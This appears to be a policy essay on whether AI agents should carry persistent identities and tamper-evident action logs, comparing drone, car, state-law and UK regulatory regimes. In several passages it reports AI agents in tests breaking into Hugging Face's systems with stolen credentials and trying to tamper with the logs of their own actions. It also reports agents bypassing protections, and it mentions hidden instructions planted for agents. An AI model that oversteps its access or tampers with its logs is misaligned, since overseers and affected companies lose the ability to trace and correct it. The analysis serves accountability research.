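The evidence that Remote ID has helped investigators is weak. In June 2024, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that many of the police forces it interviewed knew little about Remote ID or how to use it in an investigation. The FAA was still working on a way for police to quickly connect a broadcast to a drone's owner. An identifier for AI agents would likewise help only if the people who need it could look it up.

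### Recorders in automated cars

By contrast, UN Regulation 157 requires a detailed record but puts little emphasis on a name. It has been in force since January 2021 and sets conditions for cars that can steer, brake and accelerate by themselves on motorways while the driver does something else. Countries that apply it include EU members, Japan and the UK, but not the United States. Later amendments raised the maximum speed from 60 to 130 kilometres an hour and allowed automatic lane changes.

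Each car needs a data storage system that records when the automated system switched on or off, when it asked the driver to take over, when it began an emergency manoeuvre and when it detected a collision. Each entry has a date and time, and it must be possible to identify the software version in use. The main purpose is to establish whether the human or the system was driving. That question is narrower than the user's question about the ticket, which may be why regulators could agree on a short list of events.

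The data stay in the car, and new entries eventually overwrite the oldest. National law determines who may read them and how long they must be available. In Germany, the limit is six months, or three years if the car was in an accident. The regulation requires "adequate protection" against manipulation and gives erasure as an example, but it doesn't require that a successful manipulation leave a trace.

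New cars in the EU also need a separate crash recorder, which stores speed, braking and similar data from the seconds around a collision. EU law forbids this recorder to store anything that would identify the individual car or its owner. Investigators still know which car the data came from because they remove the recorder from the wreck. An AI agent has no physical body to link it to its log, so the log itself would have to identify the agent.

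Few cars have a system approved under Regulation 157, so there is little evidence on whether its recorder has helped investigators. A better-documented case is the 2018 crash in Arizona in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The National Transportation Safety Board found from the car's data that the system had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact but failed to predict their path because it kept changing its classification between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. The data were decisive in explaining the crash, but Regulation 157's list of events to record does not include how a car classifies what it sees. A recorder that met only the minimum requirements would therefore have omitted that part of the explanation.

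Recording the data does not guarantee that investigators get them, as the parties to litigation over a fatal Tesla crash in Florida discovered.

### Incident reports under US state law

The first American laws on the most capable AI models require reports of disasters and near-disasters, not everyday records. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours.

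In California, critical safety incidents include injuries or deaths that result from the loss of control of a model or the theft of its weights. They also include cases, outside testing, where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. A report of such an incident must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description in plain language, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. The business-class ticket and the leaked email in Nian and colleagues' example are both far from qualifying as critical safety incidents.

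Neither law contains a general duty to log what agents do. SB 53 requires developers who redact their published safety documents to keep the full text for five years, and the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to keep details of their safety tests. Both rules concern documents about a model, not records of its actions. Developers need some monitoring to discover incidents, so the duty to report them may indirectly encourage better logs. But that duty begins only when a developer discovers an incident, and a developer with poor logs will discover fewer of them. A legislature that wants incident reports someone can check will probably have to require the underlying records as well.

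### The UK's call for evidence

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has raised the combination of identity and protected records more directly than any of these laws. On 8 October 2026, it published a call for evidence on AI agents, which closed on 20 November. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*, counted 30 requests under six themes. One, under data security, is for evidence on structured, tamper-evident logs that record an agent's identity alongside its actions. Others concern audit trails that show what an agent did and with whose data, how logging can support multi-stage decisions, and what developers should tell deployers so that each knows its legal role.

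None of this is binding. Rijo (2026) explains in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* that the document sets out how the regulator currently reads data protection law, and that the responses will inform its guidance and a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. The ICO was already developing that code before the call. The code would carry more weight than guidance because the regulator takes a statutory code into account when it enforces the law.

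UK law requires organisations that control personal data to be able to show that they comply with data protection principles. An organisation whose agent has emailed a customer's details to a stranger would struggle to do this without a record of the agent's actions. But the law doesn't specify a format for the record, or require it to identify the agent or be protected against later edits. It also limits how much personal data the organisation may keep.

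The regulator has started applying existing law to agents without waiting for the code. On the day it opened the call, it disclosed that it had contacted OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute with enquiries about recent tests of agents. *AI agents* (Neely, 2026) mentions reports that agents in these tests bypassed protections and reached external systems, and stresses that the regulator has found nobody in breach. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) quotes the regulator's director of technology regulation, Richard Nevinson, as saying that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". The regulator also conceded in the call that policy alone can't solve many of the problems agents raise. This is clearly true of tamper-evident logs, since a code of practice could require them long before companies had agreed on how to make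 their records compatible.

### The regimes side by side

The table sets out the minimum that each regime requires. Companies may do more, and other laws may require it of them.

| Regime | What it identifies | What someone records | Who keeps it | For how long | Must changes be detectable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Provider and product | Events relevant to risks, modifications and monitoring | Provider and deployer, each for the logs it controls | At least six months | Not stated |
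| EU trading rules (in force) | Algorithm, by a code the firm chooses | Orders and transactions | Firm, with a report to the regulator | Five years | Yes, earlier versions must remain visible |
| US Remote ID for drones (in force) | Individual drone or single flight | Nothing, the drone only broadcasts | Nobody has to | No period | No, but the function must be hard to tamper with |
| UN Regulation 157 for automated cars (in force) | Software version in a particular car | Changes of control, emergency manoeuvres, collisions | The car's own storage | National law decides, six months or three years in Germany | No, but the data need protection against manipulation |
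| California SB 53 (in force) and New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developer and its model | Critical safety incidents, in a report | State authority receives the report | No period for logs | No |
| UK call for evidence (closed November 2026) | Nothing yet, asks about agent identity | Nothing yet, asks about logs of actions | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided, asks about tamper-evident records |

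## The case for a legal duty, premise by premise

No AI law in the EU or the United States yet requires agents in general to carry a persistent identity and leave tamper-evident records. Whether one should depends on the terms of the duty. A fairly complete version would have these:

- The duty falls on the operator, if the operator is a business or a public body. A developer that runs its own agents counts as an operator, even when it is only testing them. Someone who uses a commercial assistant owes nothing, because the company that runs the assistant has to keep the records.
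- It applies to any agent that can do one of the following without a person approving each step: spend money, make a contract, run code or change data on someone else's system, send out personal or confidential information, control physical equipment, or authorise another agent to do any of these things.
- For every such action, the operator records the agent's identifier, the model version, the time, what the agent did, and the delegation chain behind it, including any limits that came with the request. The identifier leads to the operator, who also states which changes the agent can undergo and remain the same agent.
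- The operator keeps the entries and sends a signed hash of the log to an independent body at least once a day. If another company hosts the model, that company keeps its own record of what went in and came out. Both keep their records for as long as an injured person can sue, and produce them when a court or regulator orders it.

The threshold depends on what an agent can do, because a threshold based on computing power, like the one in California's SB 53, would cover the developer of a large model but not the travel agency that uses it. A threshold based on money would have to be low, since the ticket in the flight case cost only $1,100. Exempting private individuals leaves a gap, because a hobbyist who runs an open-source agent at home can do much of the damage that a company can.

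### Logging, registering and identifying oneself

A legislature could also impose parts of this duty separately. A duty to log requires the operator to record what its agent did, a duty to register requires it to enter the agent on a list that someone else keeps, and a duty to identify requires the agent to present its identifier to those it deals with. American drones, for example, have to identify themselves but don't have to keep a log, while UN Regulation 157 requires automated cars to keep a log but not to identify themselves.

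Arbel and colleagues describe a detailed registration scheme. AI agents would act through a legal entity called an "algorithmic corporation", which its human owners would enter in a national registry. The registry would list the owners, the public keys of the agents that may act for the corporation, and what each agent may do. An entry might allow an agent to trade one type of asset in one market, up to $10,000, until a certain date. To make a deal, the agent would sign with its private key, and the other party would check the signature and the permission against the registry in a fraction of a second. A deal outside the permission would fail, much as a card payment over the cardholder's limit does.

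The scheme would require agents taking economically significant actions to be registered and present their credentials, and would require businesses and platforms to check them. The other party would normally learn only which corporation it was dealing with, but investigators could find out who was behind it, as they can with a payment card. Arbel and colleagues also describe a lighter version limited to high-risk fields such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure, settings such as driving where agents inevitably affect strangers, and industries where one side knows far more than the other.

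In the flight case, the registry would have shown the airline that it was dealing with the agency's agent and how much that agent could spend. It would not have shown the user's $250 limit unless the user's agent had passed it on as a formal permission. Nor would it have settled the dispute afterwards, because it lists what agents may do and keeps no record of what they did.

ai-monitor's *Gesetzliche Kennzeichnungspflicht für KI-Agenten* (2026), a German blog post on compulsory labelling of AI agents, suggests combining registration with identification. Every commercial agent would have a unique identifier on file with an authority or registrar and would transmit it with each action.

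### The argument

The argument for the full duty has four premises:

1. Nobody can assign responsibility for a harm without attributing the act that caused it.
2. Identity and records make attribution possible in cases where it would otherwise fail.
3. Operators will not supply them unasked, because others could use the evidence against them.
4. A duty would change how operators behave, or help injured people obtain redress.

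If all four premises are true, the duty has a benefit that operators will not provide voluntarily. That benefit would still have to outweigh the harm to privacy and security and the cost to operators.

### Liability without attribution

Some schemes pay injured people without establishing who was responsible. In the UK, the insurer-funded Motor Insurers' Bureau compensates people hit by drivers who can't be traced. A levy on operators could finance a similar fund for harm by AI agents, and the user with the wrong ticket could claim from it without producing any logs. The premise about responsibility therefore doesn't hold for compensation. But the fund would charge the careful airline as well as the agency whose agent drops price limits, and nobody would learn whose software needed repair.

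Strict liability, a more familiar alternative, makes a defendant pay for certain harms even if the defendant took reasonable care. The injured person does not have to prove carelessness, which is attractive for AI agents because the reasons for a model's behaviour are hard to establish. But they must still show that the defendant's product or agent caused the harm, which can be difficult even when everyone knows whose product it was.

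A lawsuit against Tesla is an example. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with the Autopilot driver-assistance system on. McGee bent down to look for a dropped phone, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. It hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo. Angulo and the Benavides family sued Tesla, mainly under strict liability, for defective design, defective manufacture and failure to warn. They still needed evidence that a defect in Autopilot had caused the crash. From May 2023, they asked Tesla for the data the car had collected just before the crash.

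Tesla replied that it did not have the full data. According to the *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025), the plaintiffs obtained the car's control units from the Florida Highway Patrol in August 2024, and their experts recovered the complete file. The experts also found that the car had sent the same file to Tesla after the crash, so Tesla had possessed it all along.

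In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Tesla had to pay $43 million of the $129 million in compensatory damages, plus $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of $243 million. Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supported" it (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla's appeal was pending in federal court in July 2026, when business groups filed a brief supporting the company (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc*, 2026).

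Dividing responsibility between a driver and a driver-assistance system requires evidence about what each did. Dividing it among three companies whose agents handled one booking would too. Under strict liability, the user would not have to prove that any of the three was careless, but a court would still have to decide which of them should pay, or how to divide the damages.

Another alternative is to presume the worst of a party that cannot produce its records. American federal courts can already do something similar when a party disobeys an order to hand over evidence. They may treat the disputed facts as proved or even enter judgment for the other side. Orrick's *Spoliation by Self-Driving Startup Leads to Terminating Sanctions* (2020) describes a judge doing the latter after AllRide, a self-driving start-up, destroyed potential evidence on a scale the judge called "staggering". The judge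 struck out the defences of AllRide and two individuals.

The plaintiffs in the Tesla case asked for a similar sanction, but the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida refused. A court may enter such a judgment only if the party acted wilfully or in bad faith, the other side's case suffered as a result, and a milder sanction would not be enough. The court found that Tesla had been negligent but had not deliberately withheld or tried to destroy evidence, and that the plaintiffs' case had not suffered because they had recovered the data in time for the trial. Tesla had to reimburse their costs. Injured people who recover missing evidence themselves can therefore no longer show much harm from its absence, while those who don't recover it may be unable to prove that it ever existed.

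Legislators can make the presumption stronger. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software sold after 9 December 2026, requires courts to presume that a product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as ordered. The directive compensates individuals for injury, property damage and loss of data, so it would not help with an overpriced ticket. A broader law could presume that every operator in a delegation chain was at fault unless its records showed otherwise. In the flight case, the airline and the user's operator could clear themselves with their records, but the agency could not. Such a law would give operators a strong reason to keep good logs without having to prescribe a format.

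But a presumption helps only if there is a known party to apply it to. The user knows which companies took part in the booking, but someone whose data was stolen by an unknown agent has no one to sue. So where the operator is known, a strong presumption could replace much of a duty to log, but it could not replace a duty to be identifiable.

### Whether ordinary logs are enough

Most companies already keep server logs, payment records and emails, and these are often enough for investigators. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online repository for AI models and datasets. How the two companies worked out what had happened is a useful test of whether attribution needs more than existing records.

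Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, when its monitoring system, which uses language models to sort security alerts, flagged it. The company used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, and reconstructed in hours what would normally have taken days. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes the course of the intrusion and identifies which credentials the intruder had touched. The company could tell that an autonomous agent system was behind the attack, but not which model the agents ran on, and it reported the incident to the police without knowing who was responsible.

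OpenAI describes its side of the investigation in a technical report. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity connected with one of its tests, but nothing at that point linked the activity to Hugging Face. The next day, OpenAI's staff examined files from an outside storage account that the agents had used and found Hugging Face credentials among them. They told Hugging Face, which confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the intrusion. Hugging Face also reported that its own investigation had found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible.

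The companies made the connection by comparing credentials, an account and a server name. Neither company reports using an agent identifier or a hash chain to do so. This supports the view that ordinary logs are often enough, even for an attack by hundreds of short-lived agents.

However, the attribution depended on OpenAI's cooperation. Hugging Face could establish from its log what the agents had done, but the name of an OpenAI server in the evidence did not prove that OpenAI was the source, because intruders often route their activity through other people's machines. The link became convincing when OpenAI found the matching credentials in its own files and disclosed them. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that OpenAI's announcement came five days after Hugging Face's disclosure. An operator who wanted to stay hidden could have deleted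 the files and said nothing, and the source might never have been identified.

The full duty might not have produced an answer sooner. A requirement to present an identifier would probably have failed, because the agents were using other people's credentials, and an agent that does this can also omit its own identifier. OpenAI also had plenty of records. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI later gave two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, about 1,300 transcripts of agents' activity, including their written reasoning. The researchers concluded that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack. OpenAI had much of the evidence, but it did not know about the intrusion, or that there was anything to look for, until a week after it happened.

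Two cheaper measures might have helped more: a register where victims could look up who was behind a server or account and whom to call, and a duty on operators to search their own logs when a victim publishes details of an attack by an agent. Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July could then have prompted OpenAI to search its logs. OpenAI found the link only because of an unrelated alert. ai-monitor proposes that developers of the most capable models inform affected outsiders within 24 hours of discovering a serious incident. That rule would have made no difference here, because OpenAI told Hugging Face on the same day it made the connection.

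The incident does support the requirement to send a hash of the log to an independent body. The outside researchers told Forlini that the agents had tried hard to tamper with the logs of their own actions.

The case for special records is stronger for disputes like the wrong ticket than for attacks, which leave traces on both sides. A dropped price limit triggers no alert and looks like a valid sale in ordinary logs.

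### Whether operators would keep records unasked

Operators keep many records that no law requires, because they need them to find faults and improve their products. Tesla, for example, collected the crash data automatically. So the premise that operators won't supply evidence unasked is false if it means they won't create any. It is more plausible as a claim about what they do with the evidence later, when an injured person asks for it.

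*Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* (Thadani and Siddiqui) reports that the car uploaded the file immediately after the crash and that Tesla's system sent back an automatic confirmation. The car then marked its own copy for deletion, which was standard practice. About two months later, a police investigator took the control units to a Tesla service centre, where a technician said the data was corrupted. The car's copy survived until 2024 because the police had kept the parts and nobody had overwritten the memory.

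Tesla explained that it had searched its servers for its own copy using the identifiers of the car's computer and of the trip, and that neither search had found the file. A lawyer for the company told the reporters that it had been "clumsy" but had done nothing improper. A manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken action to delete the copy in the central database, but Judge Bloom was not persuaded that Tesla had deliberately tried to destroy evidence.

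Given the judge's findings, the case is weak evidence that companies hide records, but much better evidence that a company should not be the only party that knows whether a record exists. Tesla had little reason to search harder for a file that might help its opponents, and the plaintiffs had no way to check its answer. Tesla's system had sent the car a confirmation proving that the company had received the file, but that confirmation was stored on a damaged computer in police custody. If the car had also sent the confirmation and a hash of the file, but not the file itself, to an outside body, the plaintiffs could have shown from the start that the file existed, and later that their copy was genuine.

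In another Florida lawsuit over a death, Electrek reported, a judge did find wilful conduct and in October 2025 sanctioned Tesla for "deliberate disregard" of two court orders to hand over data and documents. That finding fits the premise better, but it also shows that courts have some means of dealing with such conduct.

Those means are much weaker against an operator that deletes its logs early. American courts generally punish the loss of electronic evidence only if it occurred after the party should have expected a lawsuit. An operator that routinely deletes all its agents' logs after a week, before anyone has complained, will usually have done nothing wrong. If the logs are more likely to hurt the operator than help it, deleting them quickly is prudent. A fixed retention period is therefore one of the most useful parts of the duty and one of the simplest.

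The usual objection is that the market will solve the problem, because customers and insurers already ask for logs. This is partly right. A bank will not want an agent making payments that the bank cannot trace, and poor records can be expensive in court. A person familiar with the Tesla case told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute over the data probably affected the verdict significantly, although Tesla calls the dispute irrelevant.

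Arbel and colleagues expect demand for registered agents on similar grounds, but they give four reasons why demand will not be enough. The most important is that many victims never chose to deal with the agent. A pedestrian hit by an automated vehicle, for example, had no chance to ask about its logs. Agents may also lie about who they are. Some customers, such as money launderers, prefer anonymity as much as the agent's operator does. And some honest businesses would rather not ask, because checking costs money and a business that never looked can say it did not know.

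The Hugging Face incident illustrates the point about strangers, even though OpenAI was already a Hugging Face customer. A company that hosts files has little reason to ask what records its customers keep of the agents they are testing, because it does not expect those agents to break in.

Insurers are in a better position than most customers to demand records, because they pay for accidents, but they don't always want to know the cause. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025), the lawyer Mike Nelson warns Tesla owners that their insurer will probably write the car off after a serious accident, and advises them to insist that the insurer keep it until someone has established what happened. This is one lawyer's advice about wrecked cars, but the incentive is general. An insurer that can close a claim cheaply may see no reason to pay for an investigation,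 even if the result would help the next victim.

### What a duty would change

A duty could influence operators before anything goes wrong by making it more likely that they will have to pay for harm. An operator that considers only its own costs will take a precaution if

c < a × (p − q) × D

Here c is the cost of the precaution, D is the damage, p and q are the chances of that damage without and with the precaution, and a is the chance that someone traces the damage to the operator and makes it pay. Suppose the agency could spend $8,000 a year on software that checks whether its agents pass on spending limits, and that this would reduce the chance of a $1 million loss to customers from 3% to 1%. The software would prevent an expected $20,000 of damage, which is more than it costs. The agency would buy it if customers always traced their losses to the agency and made it pay. But if they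 did so only three times in ten, the software would save the agency $6,000 on average, less than its price, and the agency wouldn't buy it.

A court could instead restore the incentive by raising damages, for example through punitive damages. If customers traced three losses in ten, awards of about $3.3 million for each $1 million of damage would create the same incentive as perfect tracing. But a small operator could not pay such an award, and higher damages do not help when nobody can trace the harm. Better attribution also avoids making one operator pay for losses that others caused.

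There are no good estimates of *a* for AI agents, so it is unclear how much records would raise it. Records would have no effect if nobody consulted them. American police forces made little use of drone identifiers years after the rule took effect, and OpenAI held records of its agents' attack for a week without noticing the attack.

The objection to any such duty that seems strongest is that people who mean harm will not comply. A fraudster can run an open-weight model on private hardware, keep no log and register nothing. ai-monitor concedes that malicious operators would ignore a labelling rule, and suggests that platforms also learn to recognise undeclared agents by their behaviour.

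Arbel and colleagues respond by proposing to put pressure on the businesses that such agents need. If banks, shops and platforms had to check credentials, and shared liability when they failed to, an unregistered agent would find it hard to hold money or buy anything. Presenting false credentials would itself be an offence, which prosecutors could prove without first working out the fraud behind it. Such rules would make it harder to commit crimes that depend on lawful businesses, such as selling stolen goods or moving the proceeds. They would do much less about an agent that breaks into a system with stolen credentials, since it never asks for permission.

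The objection also assumes that the duty is meant mainly for criminals. In the Tesla case, the court attributed the missing data to negligence. In the July incident, Hugging Face's chief executive said the company strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record. Both operators were large, identifiable companies that would very probably comply with a clear legal duty. A duty that only established companies obey is still worth a good deal if they run most of the agents that can cause serious harm, but it is worth much less if cheap open models come to account for most of the harm.

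The incident provides some evidence that operators act once they know their agents are responsible. Hugging Face could fix the weaknesses in its own systems, but only OpenAI could stop the agents at their source. OpenAI ended the tests soon after it began investigating its own alert, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model that was mainly responsible. The incident does not show that a recording duty would have made OpenAI more careful beforehand.

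The Tesla case suggests that lawsuits alone may push companies in the wrong direction, toward restricting access to their data. The hacker who recovered the file for the plaintiffs told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla had since tightened access to crash data, and that the same recovery would no longer be possible. Tesla may have good security reasons. But if outsiders can no longer extract the data, injured people will depend even more on a company's willingness to find and produce it. A duty to deposit a hash outside the company and hand over the file on request would matter more as the devices became harder to open.

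The Benavides family got the evidence in time for the trial, but more than five years after the crash. Earlier access might have shortened the case, though it would not have guaranteed the result. Tesla argued that the same data showed the driver had enough time to react.

Redress also requires a defendant who can pay. Arbel and colleagues point out that the person behind an agent may be abroad, dead or without money. One common remedy is compulsory insurance, which most countries already have for cars. Insurers could offer it for agents only if they could tell which agents a policy covered and check whether a claim concerned one of them. A register and a rule for what counts as the same agent would help them do this, and so would be useful even to an operator whose agents never led to a court case.

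## Privacy, security, cost and control: the case against

Almost everything AI agents do is harmless, but a duty to keep records would cover all of it. Operators would have to store and protect records about millions of people who never had a dispute. An identity scheme would also give whoever runs it some power over which agents can operate.

### What an agent's record reveals

A browsing history shows which airlines' websites someone visited, but an agent's record can show why, because users have to tell their agents what they want. Flanagan gives the example of a traveller who asks for a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a certain price, and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. Such details appear in the limits on a request, which are also what settled the flight case. A record that is more useful for assigning responsibility therefore tends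 to reveal more about the user.

A lasting identifier makes this worse by letting companies combine what they know. If one agent books a flight, orders medicine and searches for a cheaper flat under the same identifier, three companies could match their records without learning the user's name. In their 2024 proposal for IDs, Chan and colleagues compare this to cookies tracking people across websites. They also expect pressure to attach more information to IDs over time, and warn that services could use that information to rank users and unfairly turn some away.

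Flanagan warns of this risk but does not measure it. But Kühlewind and Birkholz point out that large computer systems already use similar identifiers to trace requests, and that people routinely use the resulting data to profile accounts and gather information for attacks.

One reply is to give the agent a different identifier for each service. Its software could compute them as

IDₛ = H(k ‖ s)

where s is the name of the service, k is a secret key and H is a hash function. The airline and the pharmacy would see unrelated strings, and only someone with k could show that both belong to one agent. (The companies could still match a payment card or a delivery address.) But services could no longer warn one another. If a malfunctioning agent spammed ten forums, each forum would see a newcomer with a clean record, and only the operator could tell that all ten complaints concerned the same agent.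 If the operator ignored the complaints, nobody else could establish the pattern.

Kühlewind and Birkholz also suggest hiding the delegation chain when a request leaves a company. Normally the next company can see from the chain who took part earlier, and can tell from the trace identifiers roughly how large the task is. The sending company could replace the chain with an opaque code and keep the only key to that code. In the flight case, the key would stay with the agency, whose agent was at fault. Encrypting the chain so that a named auditor can read it avoids depending on the agency, but everyone then has to trust the auditor.

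Selective disclosure means showing each party only the information it needs. The airline could verify that an agent may spend $250 without learning about the traveller's medical condition or job interview. But a service can't notice mistakes in information it hasn't seen. If the agency's agent misstated the medical requirement, the airline couldn't check it against the original. Chan and colleagues add that a party that receives a user's identity can pass it on, even if the scheme wasn't meant to allow that.

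The user's identity could also stay hidden until a court or regulator orders its disclosure. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a trusted intermediary hold it, much as internet providers hold their customers' names and give them to criminal investigators. This protects people well where courts are independent, but it makes small claims harder to pursue. The user with the wrong ticket lost $850, which is hardly worth a court application. Getting an order also takes time, which is a problem when an agent is still causing damage. The intermediary could partly solve this by forwarding urgent messages to the operator without identifying the user.

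Under the version of the duty set out earlier, the identifier leads to the operator, usually a company, so most users would stay anonymous to the services they deal with. But they would not be anonymous to the operator, which holds the whole log, or to a government that can demand it. Chan, Wei and colleagues note that even the threat of losing anonymity can discourage whistleblowers and people with unusual ideas. This effect remains under any choice of identifier as long as somebody keeps the record.

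### Erasure and permanent records

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask an organisation to delete data about them that it no longer needs. A tamper-evident log seems incompatible with this, since its purpose is to expose deletions.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, addressed a similar conflict in July 2026 in its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026). Blockchains are tamper-evident logs that many parties copy and extend together. Part of the guidance does not apply to a blockchain that one organisation runs for itself, so it may not fully apply to an operator's own log either. But the board expects its technical advice to be useful more widely, and it rejects the excuse that deletion is technically impossible.

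The usual solution is to keep personal data outside the permanent part of the log. Suppose the user asks the agency to delete entry 4 of the eight-entry log, which contains the request for a ticket costing at most $250. The agency can delete the text and keep only its hash, L4. An auditor can still check the other seven entries against the signed root, because those proofs use the hash of entry 4, not its text. The EDPB describes the same effect for a blockchain, where the anonymised entry has lost its meaning but still lets others verify the rest.

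A plain hash is not enough, because someone could guess the text. A person with L4 could hash "one ticket, at most $250", then try other amounts and dates until one matched. The agency can prevent this by hashing the entry together with a long random number, called a salt, and deleting the salt along with the text. Or it could encrypt each entry with a separate key and later destroy that key, which makes every copy of the entry unreadable at once, including copies in backups or at other companies.

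Regulators only partly accept that what is left is no longer personal data:

- While the operator still has the salt or key, the hash and the encrypted text both count as personal data.
- Once the operator has deleted the salt, the EDPB considers that nobody should be able to link the hash to the original, provided that the salt was well chosen and never leaked and the hash function remains secure.
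- Encrypted text becomes unintelligible once the key is gone, but only until someone breaks the encryption, which the board expects to happen eventually if the data stay in place indefinitely.
- The board is most confident about "perfectly hiding" commitments. Such a commitment works like a salted hash, except that it fits every possible text equally well, so no amount of computing power can reveal which text the operator had in mind.

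Cryptographers have proved that a commitment cannot be unconditionally secure both against readers and against the person who made it. If a future computer broke the mathematics behind a perfectly hiding commitment, old texts would stay secret, but an operator could pass off a different text as the one it had logged.

The guidelines also give mixed advice on hashing. They accept keyed hashes as proof that a document exists, but elsewhere advise against putting hashed personal data on a blockchain. *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain*, a commentary by the law firm Slaughter and May, criticises the board for missing an opportunity to explain when hashing or encryption amounts to anonymisation.

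Draft guidance on anonymisation from the same month may help. According to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), the guidance follows a ruling by the EU's highest court that the same data can be personal for one holder and anonymous for another. An independent body that receives one root a day and cannot access the entries would then probably hold no personal data, even though the operator does.

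The identifier is a harder problem than the text. The EDPB treats a public key as personal data if others could reasonably use it to identify someone, and applies retention limits to both the key and everything signed with it. The EDPB's report on the public consultation (2026) lists doubts about this as a recurring theme. The rule would cover an agent that serves one person for years under one key, so a persistent identity also needs an expiry date.

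A legal duty to keep logs eases the conflict with erasure. The GDPR doesn't require an organisation to delete data that another law obliges it to keep. The EDPB gives the example of anti-money-laundering rules, under which firms must keep customers' data for at least five years. An operator that keeps the same log voluntarily has weaker grounds for refusing a deletion request. Even with a legal duty, the legislature would have to justify the retention period. Once that period ended, only the hashes would remain, and they couldn't show what anyone had asked for.

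### Stolen identities and stolen logs

Logs of what agents do for people would attract thieves. Chan, Wei and colleagues concede that leaked activity records would help attackers pick out valuable targets. The records would also show which websites an agent often visits, so an attacker wouldn't have to guess where to plant hidden instructions for the agent to read. The attacker might then extract information or have the agent transfer money.

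Identities can be stolen too. In 2011, an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued hundreds of false certificates. Someone used one to impersonate Google to about 300,000 internet users, most of them in Iran. DigiNotar went bankrupt within weeks. A company that issued identities to agents would face the same danger, and anyone who stole an agent's key could make purchases that would pass every check and appear to come from the agent's real operator.

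The innocent operator would then face signed evidence against it. Chan and colleagues warned in 2024 that relying too heavily on IDs could lead to false accusations against people who lack the expertise to challenge the system. They would not let an ID settle an investigation by itself. A legislature could follow this advice by treating a signature as evidence that the accused may rebut, and by letting operators report a stolen key at any hour.

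The best way to reduce the risk of theft is to avoid collecting the logs in one place. If operators keep their own entries and send only a daily hash to an outside body, a thief who breaks into that body's systems gets nothing readable. Short-lived credentials limit how long a stolen identity is useful. Encrypting the most sensitive fields to an auditor's key would protect them even from someone who broke into the operator's systems. However, the operator could then no longer use those fields to find faults, and a thief who obtained the auditor's key could read them all.

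A duty to retain records would make operators keep sensitive data that a careful company might delete after a week. If the retention period is three years, a single break-in could expose three years of requests. Small operators, which often have the weakest security, would have to keep this data too. Deleting the full text of requests sooner than the record of actions would reduce the damage, but it would also weaken claims that people bring late.

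### The cost of ten million records a day

Storage costs are easy to estimate. Kühlewind and Birkholz's sample action record is about 400 bytes without spaces and line breaks. A signature, a hash, longer identifiers and a field for limits might bring a real record to 1,000 bytes. Suppose an operator's agents take ten million actions a day, the operator keeps records for three years, and storage costs $20 per terabyte a month. Suppose also that running the model costs one cent per action, or $36.5 million a year.

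The table compares these short records with records that also contain everything the model read before acting, assumed to be 100,000 bytes per action.

| | Short record | Record with full input |
|---|---|---|
| New data per day | 10 gigabytes | 1 terabyte |
| Data held after three years | 11 terabytes | 1,095 terabytes |
| Storage cost per year from then on | About $2,600 | About $263,000 |
| Share of the cost of running the model | 0.007% | 0.7% |

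The prices are assumptions, but storage would be a serious objection to short records only if the real prices were many times higher. Storing full inputs costs a hundred times as much. Companies that host models would bear much of that cost, because the duty requires them to record inputs and outputs. They could reduce it by storing repeated text only once, since successive steps of a task share most of their input. The delay to each action is too small to matter.

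Most of the expense would come from work that doesn't depend on the number of actions. An operator has to decide which fields to record, write a rule for when an updated agent still counts as the same agent, protect the log, and answer requests from courts and from people who want their data deleted. If this work cost $50,000 a year, it would add about 0.14% to the large operator's model costs. A firm whose agents take a thousand actions a day would spend $3,650 a year on the model, and the same compliance work would cost nearly fourteen times that.

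Software can reduce this difference. Chan and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt, a service that automated issuing website certificates, as a model for people who run their own AI systems. A small firm could also pay a specialist to keep its log. Both options would lower the cost considerably, but the firm would still be responsible for the log's contents. A legislature would probably want to exempt the smallest businesses from every requirement except being contactable.

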